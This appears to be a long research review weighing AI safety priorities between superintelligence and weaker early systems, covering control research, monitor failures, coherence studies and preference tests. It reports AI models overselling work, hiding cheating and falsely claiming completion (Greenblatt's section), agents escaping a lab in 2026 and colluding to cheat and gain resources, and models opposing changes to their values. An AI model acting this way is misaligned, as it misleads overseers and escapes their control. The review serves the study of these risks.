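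With s = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, the minimum is much smaller, at about 4 billion bits (half a gigabyte), which a training dataset could easily contain. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

The theorem assumes that the AI knows its environment, that its goal never changes, and that which outcomes are good does not affect which are attainable. It also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, though a second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value. Companies usually stop updating a model before they release it, and the paper leaves open whether such a model would act as if it were pursuing a fixed goal.

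A larger problem for the debate about priorities is that the model compares a very competent AI with one that has no knowledge. A mid-capability system could be excellent at hacking and still make frequent mistakes, and the theorem doesn't establish how much harm that system would do.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose values match human values almost everywhere. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which can be set in four ways. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which makes the trains crash, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1.

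In one of the paper's models of optimization, settings the agent rates higher become more likely, and this effect grows with the agent's power. If all four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25 percent when the agent has no power, 70 percent when its power is 10, and over 99 percent when its power is 50.

Cross and colleagues also prove that in a continuous world, any test that tolerates error, however small, will pass some catastrophic set of values. Their proof adds a thin spike to the human values, so that the agent agrees with people almost everywhere but most wants the state they consider worst. The researchers admit that this construction isn't very natural and shows only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

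Both papers support the claim that a flawed goal becomes more dangerous as the AI pursuing it becomes more powerful, but they don't show that incompetence is safe. At the railway junction, an agent with no power over the outcome still crashes the trains a quarter of the time.

### Weak points

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this case doesn't need a sharp line between AI that people can study safely and AI that can kill them, though much of it seems to. They suspect that AI ability jumps at certain thresholds, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they call this a guess and say their argument doesn't depend on it. Sable, the fictional AI that causes the catastrophe in their book, isn't far beyond human level. A commenter under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise says that safety methods still have to work on both safe and dangerous systems, even if the move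 from one to the other is gradual.

Gradual progress could make success more likely, because each system's behavior is good evidence of how a slightly more capable one will behave. That evidence is weaker if the AI might be waiting for an opportunity to take over, just as a cashier who has never had the key to the safe hasn't shown whether they would steal from it. Much therefore depends on whether AI systems become deceptive before they become able to take over, and whether people would notice.

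A long period with human-level AI would help in another way. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies to the book that people may not need to align a superintelligence themselves, because they could align an AI of about human ability and let it solve the rest. Wentworth's slop story directly challenges this plan, since an AI could sincerely try to help and still get the answer wrong. The disagreement is partly about whether people can tell good alignment research from bad, which researchers could begin to test now on problems whose answers they already know.

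Claims about superintelligence itself are harder to test. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a complaint from Mechanize, an AI company with an obvious interest in the question, that the case for doom is unfalsifiable. Kraus's (2025) review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes the milder objection stated in its title.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points to agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. Groups of these agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain resources, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea that AI systems will work together against their developers' wishes. But the agents were not superintelligent, so these events also support the case for worrying about mid-capability AI.

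If the lack of feedback means nobody can check an AI's proposal for aligning a superintelligence, it is unclear how anyone could check a human's, since people also produce plausible theories with hidden mistakes. So even if superintelligence is the greater danger, another year of alignment research may not reduce it much.

A mid-capability AI disaster might also happen before anyone can use safety work on superintelligence. A 5 percent chance that such a disaster kills everyone first reduces the expected value of that work by only about 5 percent, but a 50 percent chance would halve it. A recoverable disaster might delay superintelligence, but it could also scatter the people doing alignment research.

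### What it asks of research and policy

Wentworth's argument is a reason for researchers to work on the problems specific to superintelligence and to learn to recognize false solutions. It is also a reason not to judge a method only by how well it works on current models.

MIRI puts more hope in governments. It thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence with something like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. MIRI aims to stop anyone from building the system at all, which is a different priority from funding alignment research. It is now also appealing to the public. In the forum post *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) describes a new campaign that includes a video for cinemas, and complains that the video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill people.

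Calls for a halt became more urgent in the fall of 2026. In September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The next day, writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said that the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

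The most detailed recent plan is Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (November 13, 2026). Jurkovic thinks that in many possible futures, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or a severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He says most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results in time. He wants them to press the labs to slow down without waiting for the government, or to lobby California to require a slowdown. He would prioritize lobbying in Washington if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

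Jurkovic wants outside technical experts to measure AI progress, track how companies use their computing power, and investigate incidents. He says some people should still work on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway. Much of his plan relies on studying current systems, and the federal part relies on one of them causing serious trouble.

In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks developers not to build AI that rapidly improves itself until they have clear evidence that it is safe. Ralston supports continued development of specialized systems, such as self-driving cars and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and wants the benefits of existing AI spread more widely.

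If such a halt to superintelligence development succeeded, people would live with mid-capability AI for longer and would probably put it in charge of more hospitals, power grids and weapons. Work on making these systems reliable and preventing their misuse would therefore become more valuable.

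## The case for dividing effort between the two

Some researchers who worry about superintelligence still want a large share of safety work to go to the weaker systems that come first. One reason is that an early system could itself do terrible damage. Another is that early systems will probably do much of the research on superintelligence, so their faults would carry over into that research.

### A fifth of the field

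Shlegeris gives the first reason in a comment on Wentworth's post *The Case Against AI Control Research*. AI control is research on getting safe and useful work out of AI systems even if they are trying to subvert their developers. Shlegeris argues that an early scheming AI might escape or sabotage a great deal of research, and that preventing this seems good in almost any future. Shlegeris finds the post a reasonable account of control's limits, but very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than about 20 percent of all safety research.

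This is compatible with Wentworth's claim that most of the danger comes from later systems. A problem that causes a minority of the risk can still deserve a fifth of the effort, especially if it is easier to solve. Shlegeris admits he has never used numbers to justify the importance of scheming. Doing so would require detailed forecasts, such as of whether escaped AIs would push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control and wouldn't otherwise have built.

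About eight months later, Wentworth replied that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Other commenters object that companies would use the same control methods to get more out of untrustworthy AI in all their research, including work on building superintelligence. Alignment research would then go faster but still not catch up with capabilities. One commenter would feel better about control if its supporters also worked for a pause. Supporters answer that this objection applies to nearly every plan without a pause, and that control was never meant as a complete plan. The objection seems to be a good argument for pairing control with efforts to slow AI down, but a weaker one for leaving early systems uncontrolled.

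### Present faults and future research

Ryan Greenblatt gives the second reason in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. On hard tasks, the models he used oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheated.

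In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its parts could run without waiting for one another and a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it didn't add a way to interrupt them. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really converted the program, it answered that it hadn't.

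Another time, several agents worked separately to improve a score, and Greenblatt asked a model to combine their methods. One method had scored high by blatantly cheating. The model reported the cheating immediately when asked, but it hadn't mentioned it before then, so Greenblatt wasted time refining the combination.

Greenblatt thinks these models' behavior probably comes from a jumble of habits, not a coherent hidden goal. In his view, training rewarded those habits because the graders couldn't tell good work from work that only looked good.

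These faults matter for superintelligence if developers hand alignment research over to AI, probably in a great hurry, as Redwood Research and Wentworth expect. Current models do worst on this kind of open-ended, hard-to-check work. Research on making AI more capable usually has clearer measures of success, so the same faults slow it less.

Companies may train models on real use to make them more reliable. This could teach a model to pursue the appearance of success over longer and longer periods, including by tampering with the records people use to judge it. A capable enough model might eventually take control because that is the surest way to keep its scores high.

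Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own experience, which is unusual because he often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks close to the limit of their ability. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming should see fewer of these problems. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, also rejects the idea that alignment is already good enough for an automated alignment researcher to do the rest. Dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved, and researchers still have to extend their methods from single conversations to vast numbers of agents.

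Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that these particular faults would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. His forecasts account for people giving models harder tasks as the models improve. But he thinks similar faults will very likely persist where work is hardest to check.

This prediction affects which work on present systems deserves charitable money. Companies have good reasons to fix an agent that leaves a customer's program half finished. A safety researcher who fixes it first may only enrich the company and speed up AI progress. Greenblatt therefore wants safety researchers to concentrate on making AI useful for conceptual research, where companies have less to gain and progress is hard to measure.

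### Bounded misalignment

Barak is more hopeful about using present systems to supervise one another. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he says that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may misunderstand its instructions or follow them in a bad way but doesn't secretly pursue some unrelated long-term goal. He doesn't define the term precisely or claim that the pattern will hold as AI improves. His example of a capable model is an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan.

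If misalignment is bounded, an AI that monitors another AI won't conspire with it. Developers can then add more monitors to catch more failures, and they can use monitors stronger than the systems being watched.

Monitors can fail together without conspiring. Suppose three monitors each miss 20 percent of failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 percent of failures. If the same misleading reports fool all three, they will still miss 20 percent. Greenblatt found that agents' reports often misled AI reviewers, sometimes even when he told the reviewers what kind of cheating to look for. Prompts and reviews tailored to the problem fixed about 80 percent of one fault and 50 percent of another. The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 did collude, though their cheating was at least related to their tasks.

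Barak accepts that bounded misalignment could do extreme harm in high-stakes uses, including AI research. He pictures AI continuously improving itself, and expects its misalignment to grow or shrink as it does, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the rate of change were exactly zero.

A small difference in misalignment between one generation of AI and the next could compound into a large one. If misalignment could be measured on a single scale, and each of ten generations were 10 percent worse than the last, the final one would be about 2.6 times as misaligned as the AI that started the process. If each were 10 percent better, it would be about a third as misaligned. Barak thinks developers can make misalignment shrink with enough investment and good execution, without new discoveries. Wentworth would presumably say new discoveries are needed, but on either view the quality of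 the early systems affects how dangerous the later ones are.

### A disaster with many causes

Barak guesses that if AI turns out very badly, no single failure will be to blame. He calls this a "hot mess", though Hägele and colleagues use that phrase for the inconsistency of individual models. Barak compares such an outcome to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to become a four-year global conflict.

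*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* sketches one way it could happen. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts new models to AI labs and national security. China responds with its own secret program, and eventually one side decides it has a temporary lead and should strike first.

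This disaster would be hard to assign to either priority, because the terrorist attack needs only mid-capability AI, while the arms race is about superintelligence. Preventing the attack would help, and so would an agreement between the two governments.

Barak's guess about likelihood is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he describes the hot mess as a catch-all, and a category that covers every combination of causes will seem more likely than any specific story. But the sketch shows how a measure against one danger can worsen another. For example, restricting access to models may prevent misuse but also concentrate power. Barak therefore favors work that would help in most bad scenarios, including better technical safety, screening of DNA orders, and laws against using AI to spy on people or seize power.

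### A model with two stages

Another commenter under *The Case Against AI Control Research* put invented numbers on Wentworth's argument. Let r1 be the risk that humanity is permanently lost during the first stage, when AI is still fairly weak. Let r2 be the risk of permanent loss from superintelligence, if humanity gets that far. The chance of surviving both stages is

S = (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

The commenter sets r1 at 10 percent and r2 at 99 percent, so humanity has a 0.9 percent chance. A billion dollars spent on control halves r1 and raises the chance to 0.95 percent. A billion spent on aligning superintelligence lowers r2 only to 98 percent, but that doubles the chance to 1.8 percent.

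The commenter concludes that both deserve billions, because even a tiny improvement in humanity's chances is worth the money. That may be right if there is enough money for both. With only one billion to spend, alignment comes out ahead by 18 to 1 on these numbers.

They also assume that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it goes to. If that stayed true, the next billion would always do more good in the stage with the greater remaining risk. The first ten billion would go to superintelligence, bringing r2 down to about 9 percent, and the eleventh billion would go to control. But the tenth billion would probably raise the odds by a smaller factor than the first.

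Someone less gloomy about superintelligence might put r1 at 20 percent and r2 at 10 percent. Halving the first risk then helps more. But suppose that those 20 percent include every great disaster, and that humanity would recover from 80 percent of them, perhaps because enough people and institutions survive. The risk of permanent loss in the first stage is then only 4 percent, and the priority reverses:

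| Risk of permanent loss | Survival with no extra work | Survival if r1 is halved | Survival if r2 is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 = 20%, r2 = 10% | 72% | 81% | 76% |
| r1 = 4%, r2 = 10% | 86.4% | 88.2% | 91.2% |

With these numbers, the reversal happens if humanity would recover from more than half of the first-stage disasters. Two people could therefore agree about how likely an early disaster is and still disagree about priorities, because only one of them expects civilization to recover.

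The formula counts only permanent loss, so the second row leaves out a 16 percent chance of a recoverable disaster that might kill millions of people. Someone who gives those deaths enough weight could still prioritize the first stage.

### How the stages affect each other

The model also treats r2 as fixed, whatever happens in the first stage. In Wentworth's slop story, early AI raises r2 by producing bad alignment research, so making early AI better at that research could reduce both risks. In the second row of the table, suppose a project halves r1 and also improves the research people do with early AI. If the better research lowers r2 from 10 percent to less than about 6.9 percent, the project does more good than halving r2 directly.

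The effect could also go the other way. A commenter on Wentworth's post worries that preventing minor disasters would remove the fear that might make people careful later. If halving r1 also raised r2 from 10 to 12 percent, the chance of survival would be 86.2 percent, slightly lower than with no intervention.

One commenter replies that this objection also applies to alignment research, and that control may catch an AI trying to do something terrible, which would give people a warning without the disaster. Another adds that people can be careful more easily when they don't have to negotiate with an escaped AI that might be attacking them with bioweapons. In Barak's sketch, the terrorist attack leads to secrecy and an arms race, so a real disaster may do little to make people more cautious.

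Diminishing returns are another reason to divide effort. Suppose the risks start at the values in the second row and halving either one always costs the same. The best use of the money is to halve r2 twice, to 2.5 percent, and then halve r1. If repeated work on the same risk becomes more expensive, it may be best to switch to r1 sooner. So even a funder who starts with superintelligence should eventually pay for work on early systems, unless that work is very expensive or does almost nothing.

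### Where the effort goes now

The latest broad survey of technical work is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, published in December 2025. It gives rough estimates of how many full-time workers each kind of research has:

| Kind of work | Estimated full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (correcting a model's behavior during training or use) | more than 500 |
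| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model) | 100 or more |
| AI-generated training data for alignment | 50–150 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model | 10–50 |
| Keeping harmful material out of training data | 10–50 |

Most of the people in the first row work for AI companies, on the teams that prepare models for release. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of the five large labs it compares, and less than 1 percent at one of them.

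Even at the top of its range, control accounts for less than a tenth of all workers in control and the first two rows combined. That is far below the 20 percent that Shlegeris defends, though he may not count everyone who corrects a commercial model as a safety researcher.

The review doesn't settle how much effort goes to mid-capability systems as a whole. It leaves out most work on misuse, policy and resilience, which a shift toward those systems would favor. It is also based on public information and only about two hours of work on each topic.

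In June 2026 the forum post *PSA* claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. The exceptions it lists are the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that develops theoretical methods; probably Sequent, a new organization; parts of Google DeepMind; and some individuals. It says most other people in AI safety test models, assess risks, work on policy or try to make current systems behave. The writers later called their title unnecessarily provocative and acknowledged that much of this other work is also meant to help with superintelligence eventually.

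A commenter who thinks highly of the Alignment Research Center's work still found the claim overstated, and counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment research. The commenter thinks methods for supervising current models and understanding how they generalize will probably remain useful as AI gets stronger, but agrees that the field underrates methods meant to work at any level of capability, since other methods might fail if AI began to improve very quickly.

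The difference between "almost nobody" and a few hundred depends largely on whether work on current models counts. The largest group is improving the models that companies sell, so Kendiukhov could be right that few people study low-competence disasters even if *PSA* is right that few work directly on superintelligence. A foundation can't reassign company employees, but it can choose what to fund elsewhere.

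Some of that research could serve both priorities. The commenter under *PSA* suggests that deliberately creating misaligned models and studying them may be one of the best ways to work on alignment.

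## Do AI failures become more coherent as models improve?

The usual takeover story depends on an AI that keeps working toward one bad goal for a long time. If failures become less coherent as models improve, a superintelligence may be more likely to cause accidents than to carry out a plan against people, which would weaken the case for putting superintelligence first. Researchers have begun to test whether failures do become less coherent, though they have used "coherence" to mean several different things.

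### The hot mess theory

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein pointed to people's habit of working against themselves and to language models. When the models misbehave, they are rarely pursuing some other clear goal. Their behavior tends to depend on chance and on small details of the request's wording.

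Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants the theory.

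The smarter one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This held among living creatures, among organizations and among AI models. The second group also ranked the AI models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The volunteers mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that people might also rank a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone, even if the two are equally coherent, because they understand fewer of the crow's actions.

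Even if the rankings are right, an incoherent entity can still be dangerous. A commenter under *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* agrees that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but points out that it is also far more capable. The commenter adds that a young orca civilization would be much better off next to a worm than next to humans, even if the worm is more coherent.

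### Measuring inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues wanted to replace these opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around their average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is then

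error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that makes exactly the same mistake every time scores 0. If its mistakes have no consistent direction, it scores 1.

The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where automated tests check the model's code. A run scores 1 on a test if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the code passes a given test in 18 of 30 runs, for an average of 0.6. The average is 0.4 below a perfect score, so bias² is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Their sum, the total error, is 0.40, and error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.6.

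The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tests included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench). Another set of questions asked, for example, whether the model wanted to avoid being switched off. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question or task. These models were leading in the summer of 2025, but companies have since released much stronger ones.

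### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most robust finding is that inconsistency accounted for a larger share of a model's error the longer the model reasoned or the more actions it took.

Some of this is unsurprising, because models reason for longer on harder questions. A commenter under *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* calls the result trivial. Harder tasks cause more mistakes of every kind, but there is no reason they should make a model pursue a wrong goal more consistently.

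Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A question might have one tempting wrong answer that a short argument leads to, and several that take a longer argument to reach. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers, whichever model was answering. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length may not be the cause.

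The results on model size are mixed. The researchers gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes and measured each question's difficulty by how long the largest model spent reasoning about it. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise.

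Error-incoherence can rise even as a model becomes more accurate and more consistent. Suppose a small model has a total error of 100, made up of 60 from bias² and 40 from variance, and a larger model has a total error of 10, made up of 2 from bias² and 8 from variance. Variance has fallen fivefold, but error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the total, has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 because bias² has fallen thirtyfold.

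In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models to imitate an algorithm that steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

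The critique argues that the smaller models missed the bottom because they lacked skill, not because they were pursuing a different goal. A commenter defends the experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target first. The critique's argument seems stronger, because every training example pointed toward the right target, so the experiment couldn't show how often training produces a wrong goal.

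The researchers also tried ensembling, or combining several attempts into one answer. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the example above, averaging four attempts would cut variance from 8 to 2 and total error from 10 to 4.

An agent often can't average over several attempts in the real world, because an action such as deleting a database takes effect the first time. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that all the attempts share, which limits redundancy as a safety method.

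### Objections and revisions

*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* mainly objects that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfect, but nearly all its error would count as incoherent. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent.

A commenter points out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, so an excellent player would look inconsistent from one game to the next.

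The critique also says that the results reveal very little about superintelligence. If an AI were hiding a bad goal, the few errors it made in tests might be random slips, so it would look friendly and slightly incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model produces one step after another, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that do so optimize a fixed goal. According to the critique, systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, but companies build them by training for that ability. Companies are also working hard to train models that can solve difficult problems over long periods. This answer is convincing, though it doesn't show that such training will succeed.

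The best defence of the paper comes from a commenter, who argues that an AI whose abilities outpace its good behavior, as in the "sharp left turn", should fail consistently because it would competently pursue the wrong goal. In one well-known experiment, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and did so reliably. If very capable models fail at random, that is some evidence against this scenario. The commenter would call it "extremely weak evidence", which seems fair for models from 2025.

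One of the paper's authors replied to the critique, agreed with some of it and promised revisions. The author said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligence.

Hägele and colleagues changed "incoherence" in an earlier abstract to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. In the revised blog post, they describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They also say that their framework limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. In the revised paper, they still claim in places that larger systems are often more incoherent, which is stronger than their mixed results support. They also say in the paper that their most striking example, Sonnet 4's changing answers about its own disconnection,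 was among the most variable in the data.

### Newer measurements

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), the most direct re-examination of the original study, found a problem in how that study scored multiple-choice answers. If a model's most common answer is right, the formula treats nearly all its error as variance. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets only 0.125.

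As models improve, their most common answer to a question is right more often, so the score can rise even if they change their answers less. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures.

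This flaw undermines the claim that larger models become less coherent on hard questions. It is less of a problem for the finding about length. Models were less accurate on questions that took them longer, so the flaw would tend to lower the score on those questions, but Hägele and colleagues found that the score rose.

Graham and colleagues also ran a new test on 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 questions on which a sensible person shouldn't waver, such as whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail the rest back. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another AI sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Each model took a single position on 71 to 94 percent of the questions.

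The researchers warn that a good result doesn't prove a model is coherent. They chose questions with clear answers, which may be the ones companies train their models to answer consistently. The test also used single replies, so it can't measure coherence over a long task.

Some deliberately misaligned models did much worse. Safety researchers make these by training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, and use them as stand-ins for a dangerous AI. When Graham and colleagues asked one such model 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?".

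This is a problem for research on superintelligence, because a method that detects a confused model may miss one with a stable bad goal. Mixing harmless examples into the training data may be a remedy. When the researchers did this with two politically slanted models, both became as consistent as the original model.

### When the training goal is wrong

Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with a known right answer. In practice, developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, as happens in reward hacking.

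Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They expect the first gap and the variance to shrink toward zero as models improve. Greater ability does not close the second gap, so they worry that this gap will come to dominate the error.

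For example, suppose developers want a controller to keep a room at 20 degrees but mistakenly train it to aim for 22. An early version is unreliable and runs much too hot, and a later version does almost exactly what its training rewarded:

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 28 | 22 |
| Variance | 36 | 1 |
| Error-incoherence, measured against 22 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
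| Error-incoherence, measured against 20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The controller's errors have become entirely random when measured against the goal it learned, but more consistent when measured against what its developers wanted. Two studies of the same system could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether its failures are becoming more coherent if they used different goals.

A study that uses only questions with a known right answer can't reveal whether a model is getting better at getting high scores in ways its developers didn't want. A model could improve at this while also becoming less biased on every science question.

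### Consistent preferences

Another way to study coherence is to ask whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property.

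A model with coherent preferences that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Larger models broke this rule less often, and the largest did so less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers also gave each outcome the score that best fit a model's choices, and these scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results.

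Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models' answers matched their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models' answers also showed more opposition to future changes to their values, but less preference for gaining power by force.

These findings suggest that models become more coherent as they grow, at least in their stated preferences. But the method forces a model to choose even if it has no preference. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When other researchers also allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o gave it in every comparison, according to Graham and colleagues. Some apparent preferences may therefore come from weak associations with the words in the question.

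*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses a harder test. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the original outcomes, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers a clean river to a new park, it should be at least as likely to prefer an even cleaner river to the same park. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes and checked whether the model chose it at least as often as the less desirable versions.

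On average, models passed only 59.5 percent of these tests. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the medium-sized one, so coherence didn't always rise with size. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped at every size, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

The test is strict because a model fails if its preference dips even slightly at any of the six steps. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one about 97 percent of the time. Current models seem to have preferences that mostly point in a sensible direction but don't form a complete, reliable ranking.

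It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. Graham and colleagues cite research from 2026 that found a model's stated preferences didn't predict its behavior on real tasks. A model could rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and still lose track of a task halfway through.

### Losing track of the goal

Researchers call that kind of forgetting goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents traded stocks for an imaginary hedge fund, with the goal of making as much profit as possible. Recent agents kept to this goal well, even under pressure to do something else. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its behavior instead of returning to the goal.

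This matters for companies that use several models on one job, because replacing a weak agent with a stronger one may not undo the damage. The stronger agent may read the record of what happened and treat the earlier mistakes as instructions.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two causes that drift can have. In one, the goal disappears from the information the agent is using. In the other, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of what it applies to. For example, an agent might remember that it must protect a file but no longer know which file.

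An agent can also become stuck on one part of its job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps searching for information it already has. In a group, an agent that checks results may reject ones that are good enough. Such agents may be consistent in a narrow sense, since they could make the same mistake every time, but they are no longer working toward the original goal.

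A post from March 2026, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests that lost information causes most of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks. It separates this from two other failures, in which an agent either doesn't check for a danger it could have discovered or understands the danger and acts badly anyway.

The post proposes a way to tell these causes apart. Researchers could remind the agent of the relevant information just before it acts and, if it still fails, give it a chance to ask for more. Any failures that remain would probably come from its values. The post gives no results from such a test, so its view of the main cause is still a guess. The results would affect what to fund, because better memory could fix forgetting but would do little about failures that come from the agent's values.

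### The coherence that affects priorities

Error-incoherence compares separate attempts at a task, but a takeover would depend more on what happens within one attempt. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of an agent, and each copy chooses a different harmful plan and sticks to it. The copies would be very inconsistent with one another, but each could still be dangerous. The author who replied to the critique calls consistency within a single run a separate kind of coherence that the paper didn't study.

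The share of errors that are random also matters less than how often errors happen. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing track at each step of a 1,000-step plan, and losing track once makes the plan fail, it finishes about 37 percent of the time. If the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, it finishes about 90 percent of the time. All its failures could be random in both cases, so its error-incoherence would be the same.

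The choice between these priorities therefore depends most on whether an AI can keep pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, despite obstacles, for as long as a serious plan would take. If many copies are running, it also matters whether they pursue the same goal. Neither the survey nor the multiple-choice tests measure this. Research on goal drift comes closer, but it mostly studies whether agents keep to goals people gave them.

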